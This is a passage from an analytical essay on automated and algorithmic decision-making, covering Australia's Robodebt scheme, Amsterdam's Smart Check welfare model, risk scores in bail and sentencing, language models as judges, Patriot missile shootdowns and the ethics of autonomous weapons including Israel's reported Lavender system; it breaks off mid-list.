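Dividing a yearly income of $26,000 by 26 correctly gives a fortnightly average of $1,000. Robodebt's mistake was to treat that average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Many different patterns of work can produce the same yearly total, and only the payslips or the employer can show which one is true. A more accurate average would not have helped either, because the law required actual fortnightly income.

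Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. Normally, someone who claims a debt has to show that it exists. Robodebt required recipients to show that they did not owe the debt, and treated a failure to respond as proof that they did. This reversal was a moral judgment about whether it is worse to let an overpayment go or to take money from someone who owes nothing.

It can be written the same way as the loan decision in the first section. Let *p* be the probability that a silent recipient really owes the debt, *D* the value to the public of recovering it, and *H* the harm of taking the same sum from someone who does not owe it. Demanding the money is then justified only when

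*p* > *H* / (*D* + *H*)

If the harm equals the benefit, the government should be at least 50% sure. If losing the money hurts a poor person three times as much as it helps the public, it should be 75% sure. A system that demands payment from everyone who does not reply, whatever the probability, behaves as if *H* were zero. Nobody had to enter that value, because it followed from the choice of what to do when someone did not reply.

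Applying Moor's test would have exposed the problem with little work. The decision had a clear standard, because pay records show whether a debt is correct. The department had already reviewed thousands of files using employers' records. It could have recalculated a few hundred of them by averaging and counted how often the results matched. The Royal Commission found that it instead launched the full online system without properly evaluating its pilots.

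One reply is that machines had little to do with this. People designed Robodebt, hid its legal problem and defended it for years. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that the scheme failed because people lacked judgment about what the machine could do. The scheme's history supports her. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version that also used the tax figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. Clerks who understood what a debt meant to a poor family applied the same rule and could produce the same wrong debts.

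The machine's lack of understanding helps to explain how the scheme grew so large, but not why it began. The old process worked partly because officers knew that people change jobs and could often check with a telephone call. Nobody had listed that knowledge as a feature of the process, and the planned savings depended on removing the people who had it. Even if the officers had stayed, they might not have stopped Robodebt, because they had little power over policy. But each wrong debt would have taken some of an officer's time, and the department would not have had enough staff to make mistakes at that rate. When the online system worked badly, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff.

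The program also let an official approve a method of calculating debts without ever deciding that a particular woman owed $5,525. This resembles Moor's imagined company, whose spokesman blames a computer for layoffs that a manager chose.

### Officials, compensation and the law

In 2021, the judge who approved the first settlement said there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later obtained many documents that the court had never seen. Its commissioner, Holmes, reported dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency.

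The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been the minister for social services in early 2015. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

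The new documents also reopened the compensation case. The first settlement had paid about $112 million, on top of refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. According to Attorney-General Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on the new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was.

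Most people who repaid money can either take a fixed $1,750 without further evidence or apply for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became ill after someone close to them died can also claim if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual ones in mid-2028. By then, some of the benefit payments the scheme questioned will be more than 15 years old.

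The law on automated decisions has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a single legal framework under which people affected by an automated decision could have it reviewed and independent experts could examine the rules behind it. It also proposed a body to audit such systems for fairness. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government would consider both. In March 2026, when the corruption findings came out, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

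A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies any use of computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. A benefit recipient could then learn that a program was involved, but not whether its method was sound.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney concludes that the reforms so far protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes. He is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the solicitors' 2018 advice. His assessment seems right, because the officials behind Robodebt already had legal advice and had to answer to an Ombudsman, and they got round both.

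### Smart Check: a careful attempt in Amsterdam

Amsterdam voluntarily did much of what the Royal Commission wanted. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because it emerged that same year that the national tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in a childcare benefits scandal that involved an algorithm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of Smart Check and is based on reporting by journalists who obtained several versions of the model.

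The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. Its designers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to those characteristics, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a high score would lead to a review by three officials rather than a refusal. One would check whether the case needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

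The city also defined fairness to mean that innocent applicants from different groups should face the same risk of investigation. When its analysts tested the first version of the model in May 2022, it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Leaving out nationality and gender had not prevented this, because other characteristics can carry some of the same information.

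Unusually, the analysts ran the same test on the city's caseworkers, who showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The model had acquired different biases from those of the people whose past decisions it was trained on, although people often assume that a model will copy such biases.

The analysts then gave less weight in training to past cases with meaningful errors from non-Western applicants, and more weight to such cases from Western applicants. In tests, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. The city tried it on live applications from April to July 2023. But according to the journalists' summary for the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the trial, now including one against women, and the city dropped the system.

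The city's panel of welfare recipients and advocates had objected to the whole idea in March 2022. They wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate. If a model caught 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest (both rates are invented for illustration), then out of 1,000 applications it would flag 24 that were fraudulent and 97 that were not. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. But even a perfectly equal distribution of needless investigations would not have answered the panel, because its members were asking whether the city should run such a system at all.

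Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the panel would never have agreed. But he had promised to find out whether the system worked, and when it did not, Amsterdam stopped the pilot after about three months, whereas Australia took four years to stop Robodebt. Switching off the model still left Amsterdam with a problem, because caseworkers again chose whom to investigate, and by the city's own figures they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

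## Bail and sentencing: whether a judge improves on a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score to help. One common tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the defendant's age and criminal history to give separate scores, from one to six, for the risk that he will miss a court date and the risk that he will commit a new crime if released. It also flags a raised risk of violence.

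Someone has to decide how much risk justifies jail, because the score only estimates the risk. As with the cutoff for a loan, the answer depends on how much weight each harm gets. If the crime that jail would prevent is four times as bad as the detention, jail is the lesser harm only when the chance of a crime is above 25%. If the crime is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The choice is often made well before the hearing. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula combines the scores with factors such as the county's resources and its tolerance for risk, then recommends either cash bail or release on a signature (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*).

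### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge cited the rating when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

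Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld his sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and when setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it must not be the deciding factor on supervision either. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score has to carry five warnings:

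- The maker has kept secret how the program weighs its factors.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its makers intended it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

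These limits are hard to apply. A judge who diverts an offender from prison because of a low score has used the score to decide whether the offender goes to prison. The sentencing judge reassured the court by saying he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, but people are bad at judging what influenced them. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it, but an observer can't check which of these a judge has done. Justice Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The lawyers could answer few of the court's questions, and the court had turned down the maker's offer to file a brief.

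The court's argument about the purpose of a sentence was stronger. A sentence is partly meant to give an offender what he deserves for a past act, and a forecast of rearrest has no bearing on that. The corrections department explained that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high risk score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

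The forecasts are not especially accurate, either. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* revisits an experiment in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. The paper reproduced this near-tie, but found that algorithms were more accurate than people who, as is usual for judges, did not learn straight away whether each prediction was right.

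### The outcomes nobody sees

A court can observe missed hearings and new arrests only among the people it released, so it cannot count how many of the people it jailed would have missed a hearing or been arrested again. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it makes judges and programs hard to compare.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them get into trouble. A program would also release 80, but would jail ten people the judge freed and free ten people the judge jailed. If six of the ten it would jail are among the 16 who got into trouble, the other ten would still be free. We don't know how many of the ten people the judge jailed would have got into trouble if released; it could be none or all of them. The program's total is therefore between 10 and 20, and we can't tell from the records whether it beats the judge's 16. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy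 in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cautions that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around the problem. From records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, they used those of released defendants to train a program to predict who would miss court, the risk state law required judges to consider. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers had the program choose the riskiest of the people lenient judges had released and count them as jailed, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. Everyone the program left free had actually been released, so the researchers could compare the results using only known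 outcomes.

In their simulation of a full policy, the program cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The "crime" here is mainly missed court dates, though violent crime fell too. The program could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. But to estimate these gains, the researchers had to make an assumption about people whom every judge might have jailed. If judges jailed some of them for good reasons that were not in the records, such as a threat to a witness, the program would do worse in practice than in the simulation. The economist Ashesh Rambachan has a more cautious estimate for the same city, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, which Courthouse News reports in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

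### When judges overrule the program

Kleinberg's study compared its program with judges who worked without it. In most courts that have a risk score, the judge sees it and can overrule it, so we need to know whether overruling it improves decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the program's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

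The researchers compared each judge's results with what the program would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that a judge who was simply more lenient than the program's designers would not count as less accurate. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Allowing for every possibility left a range of 0% to 98% for the share of judges who did worse than the program. To narrow this range, they used the near-random assignment of cases and extrapolated from judges who released almost everyone below a given score.

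They concluded that 90% of the judges did worse than the program. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random when to overrule the program.

The other 10% beat the program. They used the facts in the score much as their colleagues did, but made better use of facts it left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and they more often ordered treatment or counselling. The weaker judges gave more weight to race and set cash bail more often. They also overreacted to other defendants' cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after such a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release,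 the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. The study is therefore strong evidence against quick overrides based on a written report, but much weaker evidence about judges who question the defendant and listen to both sides.

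The city can't limit the power to overrule the program to skilled judges, because the estimates of individual judges' skill are too imprecise. It could know that about six of its 62 judges deserve more discretion, but not which six.

### Showing a judge the score at random

Ben-Michael and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by running a randomised trial in Dane County, where a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in some randomly chosen cases and not in others. Because the cases were chosen at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases 600 such people out of 1,000 defendants without the score and 620 out of 1,000 with it, then showing the judge the score has spared 20 people needless bail. This comparison doesn't require knowing how each of the other defendants would have behaved.

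Showing the judge the score made little difference. The judge's decisions matched its recommendation in about 70% of cases without the score and about 75% with it, and the error rate stayed the same. The researchers estimated that the formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The data are interim and come from one county.

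This result can be consistent with the study of the mid-Atlantic city because the two studies measured different things. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the score, the formula recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while the judge set it for 25.2%. A stricter rule leads to more needless bail even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge does. Angelova and her colleagues removed this difference in strictness by matching release rates. A program can therefore be better than most judges at telling which of two defendants is riskier and still make worse decisions because someone set its threshold badly.

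### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff. Those who barely qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion, and total imprisonment for these offences did not change. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

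This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the risk score considerably, but judges have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence. With the score in use, young defendants' chance of being incarcerated rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following every recommendation would also have reduced incarceration overall, but with longer sentences for the young.

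Those judges made mistakes by the standard of prediction, but they may have known quite well that a 19-year-old was likely to offend again and thought he deserved less punishment anyway. In a study that counts only rearrests, that leniency would count as poor judgment. This is a serious problem for applying the bail results to sentencing. The law in Angelova's city required bail judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, so researchers could measure how well they did their job. Sentencing judges have several legitimate aims, and most of them have no outcome that researchers can count.

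### Two measures of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed risk scores that the COMPAS program gave defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), ProPublica found that COMPAS was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but that among people who were not arrested again, it had rated black defendants high risk more often. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the program was fair because a given score meant much the same chance of rearrest for defendants of any race.

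Both can be right at once. In this invented example, a program rates 1,000 people from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 400 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Rearrested, of those rated high risk | 350 (70%) | 175 (70%) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Rearrested, of those rated low risk | 150 (30%) | 225 (30%) |
| Correct ratings | 700 | 700 |
| Rated high risk, of those not rearrested | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |

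The ratings mean the same thing in both groups and are right equally often. Yet someone in group A who would not be rearrested is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar person in group B. The arithmetic leaves no way out:

false alarm rate = share rated high risk × share of those who are not rearrested ÷ share of the whole group who are not rearrested

For group A that is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.125. The group with more rearrests has a larger share of people rated high risk and a smaller share who are not rearrested, so its rate is higher. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that this conflict arises unless the groups have the same rearrest rate or the predictions are perfect.

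A court could equalise the false alarms by releasing more than half of group A's high-risk defendants while still jailing all of group B's. But then two people with the same 70% risk would be treated differently because of their group. A harmless defendant in group A has a complaint if the court jails everyone rated high-risk, and a high-risk defendant in group B has one if it equalises the false alarms. The victims of anyone released might have one too. A program cannot be fair by both measures, and more data would not settle whose complaint matters most, so somebody has to choose between the measures.

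The rearrest rates may be unfair. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same behaviour, the 500 rearrests overstate how much crime the group commits, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will repeat the error. Human judges are subject to the same problems. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps across Virginia as a whole, but gaps did grow in the courts that seemed to use it most, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to be lenient despite a high score when the defendant was white.

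### Language models as judges

Unlike a risk score, which estimates one narrow thing, a language model can write a whole judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges had responded to sympathy and not much to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and changing its instructions did not make it behave like the judges.

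GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges did, if the law requires following precedent. But the test had no established correct answer. A Washington Post column, reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' response to sympathy may show fallibility, wisdom or both. The test also covered only one case and one model, which newer models have since surpassed. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner still thought AI was unlikely to replace human judges soon.

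For now, judges mostly use language models as assistants. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) is based on replies from 112 of the 502 US federal judges selected for the survey. The largest trial of such an assistant so far took place in Pakistan, with 1,559 judges in 118 courts. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that some of them learned to use JudgeGPT, which searches rulings and statutes and writes an answer with citations. These judges resolved more cases, which matters in a country with 2.26 million pending, but the number of resolved cases doesn't measure whether the judgments were right.

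The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, has gone further by offering an AI arbitrator, available since November 2025 (American Arbitration Association, 2025, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*). It handles only two-party construction disputes argued on documents, without witnesses. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and that its use is optional. The system reviews the submissions, extracts the issues and drafts an award (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*). A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, so the system does not settle the dispute by itself.

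Few legal decisions suit a machine better than this kind of arbitration, because both sides consent, the stakes are money, and nobody has to judge whether a witness is credible. The weak point is the human review. A fact sheet from the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time. Presumably much of that comes from the arbitrator doing less work, and an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may be less likely to notice what it left out. Whether this happens is still unknown. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026.

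### Mercy, accountability and consistency

The best argument for letting a program decide bail is that a defendant's freedom should not depend on which judge is on duty or what that judge heard yesterday. Both affected decisions in the city Angelova studied, and most judges' discretion led to more missed hearings and new arrests. Human judgment at these hearings may also be simpler than its defenders think. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites earlier work in which British bail decisions fitted a simple model that applied a few cues in a consistent order.

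A rule can be applied consistently and still be unjust. The same paper describes a rigid bail schedule for minor offences that tied release to what a defendant could pay, which put large numbers of poor people in jail. An individual judge can show leniency when a rule would produce a cruel result, as Virginia's judges did for young defendants.

Some of that mercy could be written into a program. A legislature could decide that youth should not count towards a longer sentence, and remove it from the score. Unlike leaving the matter to each judge, this would give everyone the same leniency and let voters see it. But it would not help with circumstances nobody thought to list, such as a defendant being the only person caring for a dying parent.

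Accountability is the other common reason for keeping a judge, and the evidence for it is mixed. Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, and in many states they have to stand for election. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before a contested election, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Missed hearings and new arrests changed little. Judges in Virginia gave Stevenson and Doleac a possible reason, which is that releasing someone who reoffends hurts a judge more than detaining someone who would not have. The selective labels problem makes this worse, because newspapers can report a crime committed after release, but no one can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended.

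A risk score can make a judge less afraid of being blamed for a decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision. Virginia designed a separate score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences, but sentences fell overall. That score may have worked the same way, improving some decisions by making judges less accountable for them.

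Bail decisions legally depend mainly on a prediction, so a well-tested score is a sensible default, provided that elected officials set the threshold openly. Judges should still be able to depart from it for reasons the score leaves out, but they should have to record those reasons. Sentencing should stay with a judge because no later event shows what an offender deserved. This position is narrower than Weizenbaum's view that computers ought never to do such work. Recording the reasons for bail overrides would also help with the problem of the six good judges. A single judge hears too few cases for a reliable measure of skill, but a court could pool the cases of all 62 judges to find out which reasons tend to be good ones.

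## Decisions to fire: missile warnings, missile defence and autonomous weapons

A crew that fires a missile at the wrong aircraft cannot undo the decision the way a judge can release a wrongly jailed defendant, and it may have only a minute to decide. People who want a human in the loop for such decisions often cite a night in 1983 when a Soviet officer distrusted a computer's missile warning. But in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were approving or supervising the launches.

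### One warning and two launches

| | What the machine reported | What people knew | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile warning, 26 September 1983 | One US missile launch, then four more, with the highest reliability rating | The satellite system was new, ground radar showed nothing, and a real first strike would probably involve far more missiles | About five minutes to report, and under half an hour to impact |
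| British Tornado jet, 23 March 2003 | A missile of the kind that homes in on radar, diving at the battery | The object sent no friendly identification signal, and the battery had no data link to headquarters | About one minute |
| US Navy F/A-18 jet, 2 April 2003 | A ballistic missile | The track came from radar alone, and the officer in charge had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered a launch | A few minutes at most |

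Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the alarm went off just after midnight. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. In 1999 he explained to David Hoffman of the Washington Post that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, the number the system had reported. He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

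Russia's mission to the UN argued in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched on the basis of a single warning system, so Petrov may not have saved the world single-handedly, as is often said. His reasoning still matters. He asked what an attack would be for and noticed that one with five missiles made no sense. A programmer could now add a rule that five missiles are not a first strike. That would help against the false alarm of 1983, but it could be disastrous if an enemy fired five missiles at the capital to kill the leadership before a larger attack.

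The Patriot crews had less information. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and can fire either on an operator's command or automatically. In its 2004 summary of the Tornado accident, Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the criteria for classifying an object as a radar-homing missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider radar picture. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

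Ten days later, the person was on the loop. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer who saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile ordered the launchers to be brought to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without anyone deliberately deciding to fire. The missile track was false, and the Patriots killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of the F/A-18.

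Petrov could wait for the ground radar, and if he was wrong his country would lose some warning time. The crew who shot down the Tornado believed they would die if they waited. So these cases do not show that Petrov was a better judge than they were.

### Crews trained to trust the software

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. It counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, nearly all clear successes. But it found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach might suit a war in which hundreds of missiles arrive at once, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each missile the batteries engaged.

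Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be false. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same four mistakes would have been less than half a percent of the alarms. The software would be equally accurate in both cases, but a crew should trust its alarms much less when only nine missiles are fired. This calculation exaggerates the problem by treating every flight as if it passed within range of a Patriot, but false alarms would still make up a larger share when fewer missiles are fired.

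After the shootdowns, the Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, to study the crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft before the war, but crews mostly practised routine drills. The Ministry of Defence found that the battery that shot down the Tornado had concentrated in training on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms. Hawley argued that automating a weapon increases the need for expert operators, much as Bainbridge had argued about industrial plants. Operators who have only practised agreeing with the machine have no real basis for disagreeing with it, even though they formally control it.

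Narrower criteria for identifying missiles and a working link to headquarters would probably have done more to save the Tornado than better training. Training alone would not have been enough, because a minute is very little time to investigate an object on a screen. Engineers and commanders could have provided the criteria and the link before the war, when they had more time.

### What the law asks an attacker to judge

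The crews and Petrov were trying to determine whether an object was a missile, and investigators could establish the answer afterwards. The laws of war also require judgements that no investigator can settle this way.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. This is mostly a matter of recognition for a tank or an aircraft, but it is harder for people. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. A camera may reliably detect a man with a rifle but not show whether he is a fighter, a shepherd or someone about to surrender.

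The rule of proportionality applies even when the target is legitimate. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Moor would have called this a fuzzy standard. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same weight to military advantage and civilian injury, and more data about the bombing would not have made them agree.

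Software can help with part of this judgment by estimating how many people are in a building and how many of them a particular bomb would kill. But it can be used to determine whether five expected deaths are too many only if someone has set how many deaths the target would justify. Choosing that number is the moral judgment, as is choosing the value for the harm to a refused applicant in the loan formula.

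This helps to explain why missile defence is one of the easier military tasks to automate. A missile has nobody aboard, and shooting it down over the sea usually endangers no civilians, so the decision depends almost entirely on identifying the object correctly. That reasoning fails when the object is a crewed aircraft, such as a Tornado.

### The responsibility gap and the well-behaved robot

Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned that this could happen, and they could not predict what a learning machine would do. The officer who sent it out did not choose the target. The machine can't be meaningfully punished,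 because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that none of them can fairly be held responsible, so using such weapons is wrong.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* by comparing autonomous weapons to other dangerous products. A society decides how often a bridge or a medicine may fail. If a weapon fails more often than that, its makers are to blame, and an officer who uses it for something it was never meant to do is to blame for that misuse. If everyone did their job and someone still died, the death might be neither anyone's fault nor an injustice. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance.

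Both replies weaken Sparrow's argument, but having a general sign for the weapon is a poor solution if he can't predict or control it. He would be agreeing in advance to take the kind of blame that fell on the Tempe driver. The comparison with medicines is better, though it works only if someone has measured the weapon's failure rate. Patients in a drug trial have also consented to the risk, unlike people under attack.

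In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow also argued that even someone killed in war must be treated as a person, which a robot cannot do. Like Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapists, this objection applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. I find it hard to apply consistently, since an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't regard its victims as persons either, and few people think artillery is wrong for that reason.

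Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. A robot need not shoot first to protect itself, and it does not get frightened or seek revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned shot against coded rules and blocks any that would break them.

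The computer scientist Noel Sharkey answered that robots lacked the sensors and reasoning to tell fighters from frightened civilians. That was a strong reply in 2012, but it gets weaker as machines improve. The lack of a record of how well these weapons perform is a more lasting problem. Armies rarely learn exactly who died in a strike, enemies change their behaviour to fool the sensors, and a good result in a desert is little evidence of how a weapon will perform in a crowded city. Arkin and his critics agree more than their reputations suggest, since he later supported a moratorium on deployment until machines met his standard.

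Arkin's comparison also assumes that the army wants its robots to obey the law. Some soldiers refuse when ordered to shoot prisoners, but a robot's restraint depends on whoever writes its rules, and a government that wanted a massacre could have them rewritten.

### Lavender: what is reported and what is known

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of an Israeli system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and did not give their names. The Guardian, which received their testimony in advance, published it too. According to these officers:

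- Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 of them.
- An officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the target was male.
- The army knew from a sample check that about 10% of the people marked were not militants or had only loose links to them.
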